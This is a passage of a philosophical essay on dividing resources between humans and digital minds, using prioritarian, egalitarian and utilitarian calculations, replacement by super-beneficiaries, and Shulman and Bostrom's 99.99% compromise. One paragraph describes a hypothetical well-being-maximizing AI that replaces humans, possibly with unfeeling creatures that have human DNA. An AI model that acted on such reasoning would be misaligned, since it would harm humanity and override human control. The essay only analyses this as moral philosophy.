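In the shared-pool case, every new digital mind starts with nothing. The results are quite different in the existing-holdings case if there are *n* digital minds and each already has a welfare of 200. A prioritarian again transfers resources until each digital mind is 10^(1/γ) times as well off as the human. At γ = 1, that means transferring 40 of the human's 100 units if there is one digital mind, 72.7 if there are ten and 79.2 if there are a hundred. The transfer never exceeds 80 units, because a human with 20 units left is already a tenth as well off as a digital mind at 200. At γ = 2, the human always keeps at least 63 units. The γ needed to protect all the human's holdings stays at about 3.3 however many digital minds there are, because whether to make the first small transfer depends on comparing the human with only one recipient.

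Under egalitarianism, adding well-off digital minds benefits the human. If each gets a welfare of 200 from 20 units, equalizing welfare gives her 9.1 extra units when there is one digital mind and 50 when there are ten, because ten minds can each give up a little. But if the ten are newcomers with no holdings, equalizing welfare takes 50 units from her.

It matters a lot whether someone provides for digital minds before creating them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a tax-funded universal basic income to compensate for human unemployment. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans, a rapidly growing population of them could soon exhaust the budget. Suppose that taxes raise 1,000 units a year, to be split equally, and that a human needs 5 units to survive and a digital mind 0.05. With 100 humans and no digital minds, everyone gets 10 units. Adding 100 digital minds reduces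 the payment to 5, and adding one more puts it below what a human needs. Digital minds could keep multiplying until there were 20,000 recipients, each getting 0.05 units, just enough for a digital mind to survive.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this would take some combination of favoring humans over digital minds and restricting how digital minds reproduce. Mathers objects that true non-discrimination may not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits only to some citizens, and few people consider that unfair to the rest. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more because they need more to survive.

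The objection is good, and it fits the egalitarian's concern for how well people live, but it only delays the problem. If each human gets 5 units and each digital mind gets 0.05, the humans receive 500 units in total and the remaining 500 can support 10,000 digital minds. That is a hundred times as many as under equal payments, but a population that doubled every month would grow a hundredfold in less than seven months.

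The remaining option is to restrict reproduction, which would normally violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit births, since otherwise a few people could bankrupt any welfare system. They might issue permits by quota, or require prospective parents to post a bond that covers their children's needs. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

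This seems persuasive, because the rule is based on a mind's ability to multiply, not on what the mind is made of. The bond is particularly useful because it gives holdings to newcomers who would otherwise have none. But such rules have to work before the copies are made. Once somebody has broken them and made a million copies, a patterned principle gives the copies the same claims as anyone else, because it ignores how the distribution came about and the copies did nothing wrong by coming into existence.

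### Replacing humans

So far we have asked how to divide resources among beings who exist. We could also decide who will exist, for instance by running digital minds on the land and energy that would have supported another generation of humans. Nobody would have to lose any holdings, and the humans who might have been born could not object because they would never exist.

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) asks whether any theory that values only welfare can count replacing all humans with super-beneficiaries as a change for the worse. He assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her well-being. A principle he calls Beneficent Replacement holds that swapping a happy human for ten such beings always makes a population better. Suppose we start with a hundred humans and make this swap a hundred times. If each step is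 an improvement, the final world of a thousand super-beneficiaries and no humans is better than any mixture along the way.

The reasons for accepting the principle vary with the theory. If the human's welfare is 1 and her ten replacements have 100 each, every swap raises the total by 999. Every swap also raises the average, the first from 1 to about 10. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare counts the human as 1 and each replacement as 10, so the sum rises by 99. Hong adds that giving no value to welfare above the highest human level wouldn't prevent this result, since ten lives at that level are still worth more than one.

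He slightly overstates the case for average utilitarianism. A swap adds 999 units of welfare and nine extra lives, so it raises the average only if the average is below 111. In his chain the average never exceeds 100, so every swap raises it. In a world where other beings averaged 10,000, the ten newcomers would lower the average. Average utilitarianism would still favor removing the human, though, because removing her and replacing her with nobody would raise the average. The size of the existing population can also matter in another way. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that when a large enough background population lies beyond our influence, many theories that don't simply add up the value of each life agree in practice with some theory that does.

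Giving extra weight to the worse off protects humans much less against replacement than against a transfer. In the existing-holdings case, γ = 4 leaves the human with everything, because a further benefit to a digital mind already at 200 adds little moral value. Creating a digital mind, by contrast, adds the moral value of its whole life. As long as good lives have positive value, ten excellent lives therefore count for more than one good one at any γ. Equality doesn't count against replacement either, since everyone in the final population is equally well off.

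Theories that consider only whether particular people gain or lose do better. On a strict person-affecting view, as Hong describes it, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Being created does not make anyone better off on this view, so the swaps do not improve the outcome. They do not make it worse either, but the outcomes can't be equally good. Suppose that a world with only humans and one that also contains a mind called Super Siri were equally good. Making Super Siri a hundred times better off would then make the second world better than the first, even though nobody from the first world has gained. The two worlds must therefore be incomparable on the strict view.

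The strict view also faces Temkin's problem about choices that affect who will exist. Suppose exploiting natural resources benefits present people but leads to future people at a welfare level of 50 instead of *different* future people at 100. Nobody is worse off, so the strict view can't call exploitation the worse choice. Weaker views can, because they treat effects on particular people as only one consideration. But they can also accept replacement. Mathers points out that someone can be neutral about creating happy people without holding that every improvement must benefit somebody. The objections to strict views therefore don't by themselves support creating super-beneficiaries.

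Some would avoid the problem by not creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating posthumans with greater status, power or capacity for well-being. But Shulman and Bostrom also note that, for anyone who greatly values adding good lives, never creating super-beneficiaries would waste most of the future's potential.

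Another option is to accept that replacement would make the world better and forbid it anyway. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers a system trained to maximize well-being, which might replace a hundred humans with a million super-beneficiaries that are each ten times happier. Training it to believe that humans are more valuable could backfire, because it might conclude that human DNA is what matters and replace us with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. The paper proposes giving the system a duty not to cause human extinction, whatever it believes about value.

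### Priority for the worse-off group

Hong does not reject such duties, but he wants a defense of humanity that can also be accepted by people who judge acts only by their consequences and consequences only by welfare. He proposes giving priority to worse-off *groups*, which he thinks we already care about. If two equally well-off people are equally qualified for a job, many of us would see more good in hiring the one from a historically marginalized group. And we might prefer a nature reserve that gives 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year to a mall that gives 1,000 humans 1 unit each and leaves no polar bears.

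He first adds up the welfare within each group, then applies a function that flattens as the group's total rises, and finally adds the results. If humans get *x*% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get *y*%, and the super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient, the square-root version tells us to maximize

√*x* + √(1,000*y*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

This is the earlier prioritarian division with groups in place of individuals, a conversion rate of 1,000 and γ at 0.5. The formula gives *y* = 1,000*x*, so *x* = 100/1,001, or about 0.1%. The natural logarithm corresponds to γ = 1, so each group gets half.

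Hong finds it striking that an efficiency of 10,000 with the square root gives humans 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom suggest as a compromise. This is a coincidence, since he chose the square root for its simplicity. At γ = 2, humanity would get about 97%. The framework can therefore support almost any division, and choosing a particular one needs an argument from outside it.

This view solves the problem of numbers. Its formula doesn't include *n* or any other head-count, so copying a digital mind a million times does not reduce humanity's share. Unfortunately, the formula doesn't include the number of humans either. Suppose one human shares our 100 units with a hundred digital minds, each with a conversion rate of 10. On the logarithmic version, she gets 50 units and they get half a unit each, so her welfare is 50 and each of theirs is 5. One more unit would do ten times as much good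 for digital minds that have only a tenth of her welfare, but she would still get it under this view.

Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can come before a large benefit to a worse-off individual in a richer group. Otherwise, he says, needy super-beneficiaries with slightly less than average human welfare could crowd out human needs entirely. But most people who want priority for the worse off care about how individuals fare, and it is hard to explain to a digital mind with a welfare level of 5 why the number of other digital minds means a human at 50 should come first.

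### Which groups count?

Direct published replies to Hong are hard to find, so most of the objections in print are ones he raises himself. (Kim (2025), in *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing*, addresses the wider question of how to combine human and AI well-being. One of the approaches Kim analyzes treats the two as equally significant.)

The first objection is that the view's verdicts depend on how we draw the groups. If each individual is a group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and digital minds form one group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. Hong suggests that a grouping matters if it helps explain vast differences in welfare, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He doesn't make this a requirement, so humans far outnumbered by AIs with ordinary human welfare might also count as a minority with special claims,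 much as Cantonese speakers in China might deserve their own schools and news channels.

But digital minds could belong to many groups. If they form ten, the logarithmic version gives each of the eleven groups, including humanity, an equal share, so humanity's share falls from 50% to 9.1%. A single human sharing with ten individual digital minds gets the same share at γ = 1, so the problem of numbers returns. In reply to a related worry, Hong argues that we can't make every new super-beneficiary its own group, because we would have to give each one completely different social treatment. This may rule out a million groups, but probably not ten, given how much digital minds could differ from one another.

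Hong offers no general theory of groups. He was more pessimistic in an earlier draft, posted under the initials FSH, where he doubted that anyone could find a good one. He now compares his position to the philosopher David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. That account relies on similarity between possible worlds, and we judge which worlds are similar partly by asking which of those statements are true. We can still learn something about their logic from Lewis's account. Likewise, Hong thinks we can judge which groups matter by asking which transfers between them seem good. The comparison shows that his view can be coherent without a general theory of groups. But if we identify the groups by consulting our intuitions about who should get the resources, the view can't give much independent support to the intuition that humans should get some.

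Counting past welfare creates another problem for Hong's view. He accepts that if ancient Egyptians had a golden age, an Egyptian today may have a weaker claim to a chocolate bar than an equally well-off person from another group. He considers this an advantage, because it explains why a group might deserve reparations after its members have caught up. But humanity has a long past, unlike digital minds. If past humans enjoyed a total welfare of *H*, measured in the same units as the welfare humans would get from the pool, the logarithmic version gives humans (100 − *H*)/2 percent of the resources. Humans get nothing once *H* reaches 100, the welfare they could get from the entire pool. Hong could count only future welfare, but then he would lose his explanation of reparations.

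### Neglecting the masses

Hong worries more about a case with two groups, the Few, a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses, an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or add one more royal to the Few, whose life would be merely okay. The Masses are so numerous that their total welfare is higher, so they count as the better-off group. If the function flattens fast enough, adding the new royal is better.

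Neither function he uses to calculate humanity's share has this result. With the logarithm, doubling the Masses' welfare adds ln 2, or 0.69, however many of them there are. If the Few have a total of 100 and the new royal has 5, creating her adds only ln 1.05, or about 0.05. The square root favors the Masses even more strongly. The problem arises for any γ above 1 if the Masses are numerous enough. At γ = 2, for example, doubling the Masses' total welfare *M* adds 1/(2*M*), which is less than the new royal adds once *M* exceeds 1,050. Only values of γ above 1 give humanity more than half of all resources, so a defender of humanity who is content with half can avoid this case.

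Hong considers two replies. One is to stop adding up welfare within groups and use the philosopher Thomas Hurka's variable value view, on which extra lives add less and less value as a population grows and the average comes to matter more. Huge numbers of barely good lives would then no longer make the Masses a well-off group. The other is to accept the verdict, because the alternatives are dangerous for humans. Humans are the Few compared with insects, so a theory that always favors the group with the lowest average welfare might give everything to insects. But humans are the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, who might get everything under a theory that always favors the group with the highest average.

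Other arguments besides Hong's face the danger from below. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. According to Schwitzgebel's summary of the review, all three endorse general principles that invite us to put human interests far below those of animals or near-future AI systems, but then propose fairly conservative policies. Hong is at least open about adjusting his theory to avoid such results, and says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". But someone who doesn't already share that aim has little reason to make the sacrifices.

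### Worlds that cannot be compared

Priority for groups also seems to favor dividing people. Suppose a united population has a total welfare of 1,000, and slightly oppressing its bald members splits it into two groups with about 500 each. If each group's value is the square root of its total welfare, the overall value rises from about 32 to about 45, so the oppression appears to make the world better under this principle.

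Hong blocks this by holding that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so creating a group makes the world neither better nor worse. He therefore has to say that oppressing bald people until they form a separate group does not make the world worse, which he admits is unsavory. A weaker principle could condemn the oppression by also considering total or average welfare, but he rejects it because those considerations might then favor replacing humanity.

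The incomparability also limits what he can say about replacement. He distinguishes a future with only humans, one that humans and super-beneficiaries share, and one where super-beneficiaries replace us. The last two are comparable because they contain the same groups: humanity already exists, so it counts as a group even if it later dies out. Of these two, sharing is better. But the future with only humans is incomparable with both, so the view gives us no reason either to create super-beneficiaries or to refrain. Even if we knew that creating them would unavoidably lead to our replacement, the view would not imply that a future with only humans is better.

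## How should resources be shared when welfare or the right principle is uncertain?

So far we have assumed that the human gains 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources and the digital mind gains 10. An official dividing real resources would have to guess these rates. She might not know which party gains more welfare per unit, whether the digital mind has any welfare, or which theory of distribution is correct.

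### Equal shares from equal ignorance

The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that not knowing who gets more satisfaction from income is a reason to divide it equally. He wanted to maximize total satisfaction, and he granted that people differ in how much they get from income. But he thought nobody could find out who gets more, so an unequal division would give that person the larger income only by luck.

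Suppose the official knows that *x* units would give one party a welfare of 10√*x* and the other a welfare of √*x*, but thinks each party is equally likely to be the more efficient one. An even split of 100 units produces a total welfare of 11√50, or about 78, whichever party is more efficient. Giving everything to one party produces either 100 or 10, for an average of 55. Smaller departures from equality also lower the average total. With a 60–40 division, the total rises by 6.0 if the more efficient party gets the 60 units and falls by 6.8 if it gets the 40.

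The argument for dividing resources evenly depends on diminishing returns. If each party is equally likely to turn resources into welfare at a constant rate of 10 or 1, each unit yields 5.5 in expectation, whoever receives it. Every division of 100 units then has an expected total of 550, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer an even one.

A prioritarian does have a reason to divide equally under ignorance. Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, revisited Lerner's argument. In Sen's version, as Stewart (2021) presents it in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, the official need not add up welfare. Equal division still has the highest expected value on any measure of social welfare that rises with each person's welfare, does not depend on who has which level, and is concave, which roughly means that it never gives extra weight to the better off. At γ = 2, for example, a prioritarian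 who knows that the digital mind has the constant rate of 10 gives the human 76 units, but one who has no idea which party has that rate gives her 50. Ignorance therefore gets the human more from utilitarians but less under strong priority to the worse off.

Lerner's argument for equal shares also requires the uncertainty to be symmetrical. With square-root returns, an official who is 60% confident that the digital mind is the efficient party should give it about 66 units, and one who is 90% confident should give it about 96. Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes to efficiency are evidence that the digital mind is more likely to be the efficient party, though satiable minds complicate this inference. Lerner's argument seems better suited to a batch of digital minds that differ from one another in ways nobody can detect. It could support equal shares within the batch without supporting equal shares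 between the batch and the humans.

In his review *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947), the economist Milton Friedman reached a similar condition by replacing Lerner's appeal to equal ignorance with the assumption that unequal incomes are statistically independent of people's capacity to enjoy them. An official who pays humans and digital minds on different scales violates this condition if the two groups differ in their average capacity to enjoy income.

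Friedman's main objection, which he took from Henry Simons, was that Lerner's argument makes equality depend on ignorance. He imagined that we could measure people's capacity for satisfaction and found that a hundred Americans were enormously more efficient "pleasure machines" than anyone else. To maximize total satisfaction, each would need an income ten thousand times that of the next most efficient person. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept this, and concluded that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction.

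With square-root returns, an income ratio of ten thousand requires a capacity ratio of only a hundred, less than the factor of 120 in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. A utilitarian official would also have a good reason to develop the technique, because learning who is efficient raises total welfare from about 78 to about 100 in the case with rates of 10 and 1. The human keeps half of the pool only until someone learns who is more efficient.

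According to *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007), Lerner's most controversial assumption is that ignorance justifies assigning equal probabilities. Stewart quotes the economist I. M. D. Little's retort that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." One reply avoids probabilities by choosing the division with the best worst-case result. An even split guarantees 78, while any other division could yield less. But Stewart points out that this rule can be absurdly cautious, since it would reject an option that was slightly worse in one possible case and almost infinitely better in ninety-nine others.

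Stewart instead represents complete ignorance by the set of *all* probabilities. For the human and the digital mind with square-root returns, every division from 99–1 to 1–99 is then best on some probability in the set, so a rule that permits whatever is best on some probability permits all of them. A rule based only on the best possible outcome rejects the equal division, because a 99–1 division might produce a total of 100. Stewart shows that most of the rules he considers permit the equal division, but only the more cautious ones require it, and then only if social welfare is sufficiently averse to inequality. This is a much weaker conclusion than Lerner wanted.

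### When the digital mind may have no welfare

The official might doubt that the digital mind has any welfare. Suppose the probability that it does is *p*, and its conversion rate is 10 if it does and zero if it doesn't. With constant rates, a unit of resources has an expected yield of 10*p* for the digital mind and 1 for the human. A utilitarian therefore gives the digital mind the whole pool if *p* is above 10% and nothing if it is below. At a rate of 120 the cut-off is about 0.8%, so a utilitarian who was 99% sure that the digital mind had no welfare would still give it the whole pool.

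A prioritarian who weighs final outcomes works out the moral value of each possible outcome and then averages over the probabilities. At γ = 1, she wants to make

ln *h* + *p* ln(10*d*)

as large as possible. One more unit adds 1/*h* if it goes to the human and *p*/*d* if it goes to the digital mind. These are equal when *d* = *ph*, so the digital mind gets 100*p*/(1 + *p*) units. For other positive values of γ, the same reasoning gives

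*d*/*h* = (10*p*)^(1/γ)/10.

The digital mind then gets the following numbers of units:

| Probability of welfare | Utilitarianism | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 10% | anything from 0 to 100 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 100 | 71.4 | 33.3 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 23.1 |

If the digital mind has a 10% chance of having welfare, every prioritarian gives it 9.1 units. An extra unit then produces the same expected welfare for either party, so the split depends only on who would be worse off. With 9.1 units, a digital mind that has welfare would be as well off as the human. Below 10%, stronger priority to the worse off helps the digital mind, because it might have welfare and be left with almost nothing. Above 10%, stronger priority helps the human.

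In the existing-holdings case, the digital mind's possible welfare of 200 weakens the case for giving it more. A small initial transfer to it is an improvement only if *p*, the probability that it has welfare, is above 2^γ/10, which is 20% at γ = 1, 40% at γ = 2 and 80% at γ = 3. At γ = 1, the best transfer is 40 units if the digital mind is certain to have welfare and 20 units if the probability is 50%.

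Prioritarians could instead apply their weights to each party's *expected* welfare. An example from the economist Peter Diamond gives some support for looking at prospects. Two people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided, and we can either give it to the first person outright or toss a coin. Only one person gets the good either way, but the coin gives the second person a fair chance. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) defends judging by final outcomes against Diamond's criticism, while also considering how to make room for this kind of fairness.

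Weighing final outcomes seems clearly better, however, when the doubt is about whether a system has welfare at all. If the digital mind has a 1% chance of welfare, its expected welfare is the same as that of a mind that certainly has welfare and has a conversion rate of 0.1. A prioritarian who used expected welfare would give it 50 units at γ = 1 and 76 at γ = 2, where poor converters get more. At γ = 2, the less likely the system was to have welfare, the more it would receive. This case also differs a lot from the coin toss, which gives a real person a chance. There is a 99% chance that the system has no welfare, in which case there is nobody to treat fairly.

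It is hard to estimate *p*. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 20% that one will exist by 2030, but the official needs a probability for one particular system. The estimate also depends on what welfare is. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that digital minds might lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure might put *p* near zero for such a system, while someone who thinks it is the satisfaction of desires might put it near one.

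Uncertainty about the number of digital minds can also outweigh a low probability that each has welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mentions that one model on one cluster of processors might supply the conversation of a hundred virtual friends. If each of *n* possible minds has a probability *p* of welfare, a prioritarian with γ = 1 gives the human 100/(1 + *np*) units. At *p* = 10%, the human gets 90.9 units if the model is one possible mind and 9.1 if it is a hundred. The official could therefore be quite sceptical about digital welfare and still give away most of the pool if she counts each virtual friend as a possible mind.

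### Is there a common scale?

Every conversion rate so far depends on a unit of welfare being the same size in a human and in a digital mind. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, we can't derive that unit from choices alone. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, the best way to rank outcomes for society is by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, his theorem doesn't determine the weights.

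One family of methods gives every agent equal influence. In a simple version, each party's welfare runs from 0 if it gets none of the pool to 1 if it gets all of it. If welfare rises at a constant rate with resources, the human scores *h*/100 and the digital mind scores *d*/100. Every division then has the same total, and the digital mind's tenfold advantage disappears. If welfare rises with the square root of resources, the best division is 50–50. Anyone who adopts this method therefore settles the dispute about super-beneficiaries by choosing the units in which welfare is measured.

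Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods ignore bargaining power. A powerful agent with good alternatives gets the same weight as a powerless one, and may have little reason to cooperate on those terms. Weights based on bargaining would solve this and keep super-beneficiaries from dominating beyond their power. But Shulman and Bostrom think this comes close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what the vulnerable could bargain for.

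Feelings are also hard to compare. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, points out that two people who both accept classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some no human has had. Two sincere utilitarians could therefore assign the same digital mind very different conversion rates, such as 1,000 and 0.1.

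Averaging over such estimates can mislead. Suppose we think the digital mind is equally likely to get ten times as much welfare as the human from each unit, or a tenth as much. If we fix the human's rate at 1, the digital mind's expected rate is (10 + 0.1)/2, or 5.05, and a utilitarian gives it everything. If we fix the digital mind's rate at 1, the human's expected rate is 5.05, and she gets everything. Lerner's calculation avoided this problem because it measured both possible rates, 10 and 1, on a scale that was not defined by either party's rate. One reason to fix the human's rate is that our own experience is the only kind we know directly. But doing so would systematically favor whichever minds we understood least, because wider uncertainty about the ratio raises its average.

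Friedman thought that talk of people's capacity for satisfaction was empty unless measuring it was at least conceptually possible. If nobody could compare a human's welfare with a digital mind's even in principle, we couldn't use utilitarianism, prioritarianism or welfare egalitarianism to divide resources between them. We could still give them equal shares, respect entitlements, or follow Howells-Whitaker and Lazar in refusing to base claims on inner experience. But it is hard to accept that no comparison is possible. A digital mind in agony surely has more at stake than a human with a mild itch, even if we can't say how many times more.

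### When the principle itself is uncertain

An official who had measured everyone's welfare perfectly might still be unsure whether utilitarianism is right. She could act on whichever theory she thought most probable. If she were 51% confident in utilitarianism, she would give the human nothing from the shared pool, even though she thought it almost as likely that this was a serious mistake.

The official could instead weight the stakes under each theory by her confidence in it. Suppose she has 10% confidence in utilitarianism and 90% in a view that favors an even split. Under utilitarianism, giving everything to the digital mind is better than an even split by 450 units of welfare (1,000 against 550). If it is 30 units worse under the other view, the expected gain is 45 and the expected loss is 27, so she should give the digital mind everything. Utilitarianism then determines her choice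 even though she thinks it is probably false, because more is at stake under it. This method also needs a common scale for the two theories, which may be harder to find than one for two minds.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related uncertainty, about whether creating good new lives has value or whether existing people should come first. They accept that some methods of handling this uncertainty would require spending everything on creating super-beneficiaries, even if we thought this unlikely to be the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think that spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

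One way to reach this result is to divide the pool among the theories in proportion to their probabilities, then distribute each part as its theory recommends. With a 60% probability for utilitarianism and 40% for equality of welfare, the human would get 36.4 units. The method is crude, but it doesn't require a common scale for comparing the theories' stakes, and it prevents a theory with enormous stakes from determining the whole allocation.

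### Almost everything for digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the conflict may be less severe than it looks, because a compromise could do extremely well by two opposed standards. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For humans, they suggest, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make possible a world many orders of magnitude richer than ours. It therefore seems attractive in advance to accept lower chances of both A and B in return for a better chance of C. This hedges against moral error, reflects the variety of people's values, and may be acceptable to parties with different aims.

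A utilitarian gives up very little by accepting C instead of B. If humans might otherwise keep everything (A), she should prefer a guarantee of C to a gamble between A and B whenever the chance of A is above 0.01%. If C really is 90% as good as A for humans and B is worth nothing to them, humans should prefer the guarantee whenever their chance of getting A is below 90%.

The 90% figure requires a great deal of wealth, however. In the shared-pool case, 0.01% of the resources is 0.01 units, which would give the human a welfare of 0.01 instead of 100. Assuming that humans currently hold everything, total wealth would have to grow ten-thousandfold just for that share to keep a human population of constant size as rich as it is now.

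Beyond that, the result depends on how fast human returns diminish. Suppose present human wealth is 1, future human wealth is *w*, and we measure human gains relative to the present. The following table shows the gain from C as a share of the gain from A.

| Growth in total wealth | Human wealth under C | Welfare proportional to *w* | Welfare = ln *w* | Welfare = 1 − 1/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
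| 10⁴ | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 0.01% | 33% | 99% |
| 10⁹ | 100,000 | 0.01% | 56% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ | 0.01% | 90% | over 99.99% |

The last column supports Shulman and Bostrom. If human welfare approaches a ceiling in this way, C is 90% as good as A after growth by a factor of about 100,000. With logarithmic returns, which already diminish quite fast, the required factor is 10⁴⁰. Forethought expects that the people who decide how a society with advanced AI develops could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. At a million times today's wealth, with logarithmic returns, humans should accept a guarantee of C only if their chance of getting A is below a third.

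Some people's returns to resources might not diminish at all. Forethought points out that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more copies of herself. She might also want to collect galaxies, or to own larger works of art than her rivals. No amount of growth can satisfy everyone who wants more than the others. Forethought also estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, which suggests that the very rich don't run out of other uses for money as soon as we might expect.

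However, a person's welfare may have a ceiling even if her wishes do not. A human with a hundred times today's average wealth would probably have a very good life, and it is hard to feel that she has lost two thirds of what matters, even if a logarithmic utility function implies that she has. The compromise looks strong if the aim is for humans to live well, and much weaker if they are entitled to a large part of the universe. Forethought describes a similar bargain in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, which many people would consider plenty, and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach.

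The two standards also leave out other principles. A sufficientarian could readily accept policy C if 0.01% gave every human enough and every digital mind had enough too, but an egalitarian who objected to gaps in welfare could not accept it, since the digital minds might be far better off than the richest human. If the supposed super-beneficiaries turned out to have no welfare, policy C would have wasted 99.99% of all resources. Humans would want more than the 10% probability that satisfies a utilitarian in the shared-pool case before agreeing to it.

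Shulman and Bostrom would include protection against terrible lives in any compromise. Humans can flourish without anyone creating superhumanly miserable minds, and such misery is extremely bad on nearly every moral view. They therefore favor measures to prevent the efficient production of suffering, even if those measures place some burden on humans.

### Would humans keep their share?

The best arguments for policy C apply before anyone knows which side will prevail or which theory is right. Some of them may no longer apply once digital minds exist and hold 99.99% of resources. If a utilitarian became certain of her view, and humans could no longer threaten her plans, she would think humans were making poor use of their 0.01% of the universe. Though small, that share could support an immense number of excellent digital lives.

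Shulman and Bostrom recognize that a good compromise is easier to design than to keep. To keep it, they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will build the same commitment into their successors. To judge whether such measures are moral, they propose asking whether we would accept them among humans. They endorse, at least as a test, the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence.

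The strength of humans' claim to a protected share of resources depends on the reason for it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories could entitle humans to a large share while they hold great power over digital minds. That justification would disappear if humans lost that power. Humans might also claim the right to favor members of their own community, as states do when they help poor citizens more than poorer foreigners. But digital minds that work as advisers and assistants could belong to our communities more fully than humans on the other side of the world do. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar claims of group privilege to justify oppressing other humans.

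They offer a gentler comparison with minorities that societies protect at considerable expense, including elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparisons with elderly and disabled people are the most convincing, because those groups' claims rest on need. Humans who could not survive on a digital mind's income would have a similar claim, but only to what they needed to live decently, which might be far less than a 0.01% share.

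A promise could justify the rest. If humans helped create digital minds and gave up their chance of keeping everything, on the understanding that they would keep a small share, taking that share later would break terms that had benefited the digital minds. This argument depends on history, so a strictly patterned principle cannot accommodate it. It is also imperfect, since the digital minds did not exist when humans set the terms. But they would have received nearly everything under those terms, so it is hard to argue that the bargain wronged them.

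The case is harder if some digital minds are badly off. Suppose a careless owner creates a digital mind that has no resources, while every human is a hundred times as rich as people are today. The new mind did not benefit from the compromise, and its need gives it a strong claim on those with plenty. That would be a reason to help it, mainly from the other 99.99% of resources and perhaps partly from the humans' share.

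Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether we may design digital minds to support human privileges. Genetically engineering children to do so would trouble many people, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a digital mind need not have hidden desires that conflict with the engineered ones, especially if the designers add respect for humans with a "light touch". *Digital Minds*, an essay on research questions in the field, cites the worry that it could be a moral tragedy to create sophisticated conscious beings merely to serve us, even if they consented enthusiastically.

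That worry is much more serious for a mind built to serve than for one that owns nearly everything and leaves humans 0.01%. Still, a designer who builds a mind to agree can't use its agreement as evidence that the terms are fair, because a mind built to accept policy A, under which it gets nothing, would agree just as readily.
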